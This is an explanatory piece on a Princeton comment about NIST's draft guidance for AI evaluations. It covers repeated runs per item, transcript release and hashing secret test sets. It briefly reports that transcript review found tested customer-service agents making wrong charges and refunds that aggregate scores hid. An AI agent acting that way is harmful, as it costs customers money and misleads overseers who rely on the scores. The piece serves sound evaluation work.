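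According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each item as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft treats the number of runs per item as a balance between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They used five per task in their own study of 14 leading models. A single run cannot show whether a model that scores 70% always fails the same 30 tasks out of 100 or a different 30 each time. If the failures are always the same, a company can give those tasks to people, but if they vary, it cannot know which results to check.

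The argument is strong for agents that will work unsupervised, but a regulator who only wants a more precise average would usually do better to spend the same money on new items.

The Princeton researchers also want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging safety. They had a model read full transcripts of customer-service tests, and it found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores did not show. But a transcript usually contains the test item, so publishing every transcript would reveal a secret set. The owner could release a random sample of transcripts and replace the items in them. For the remaining items, the owner could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of items. An auditor who later sees the file can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has changed the items since the test.
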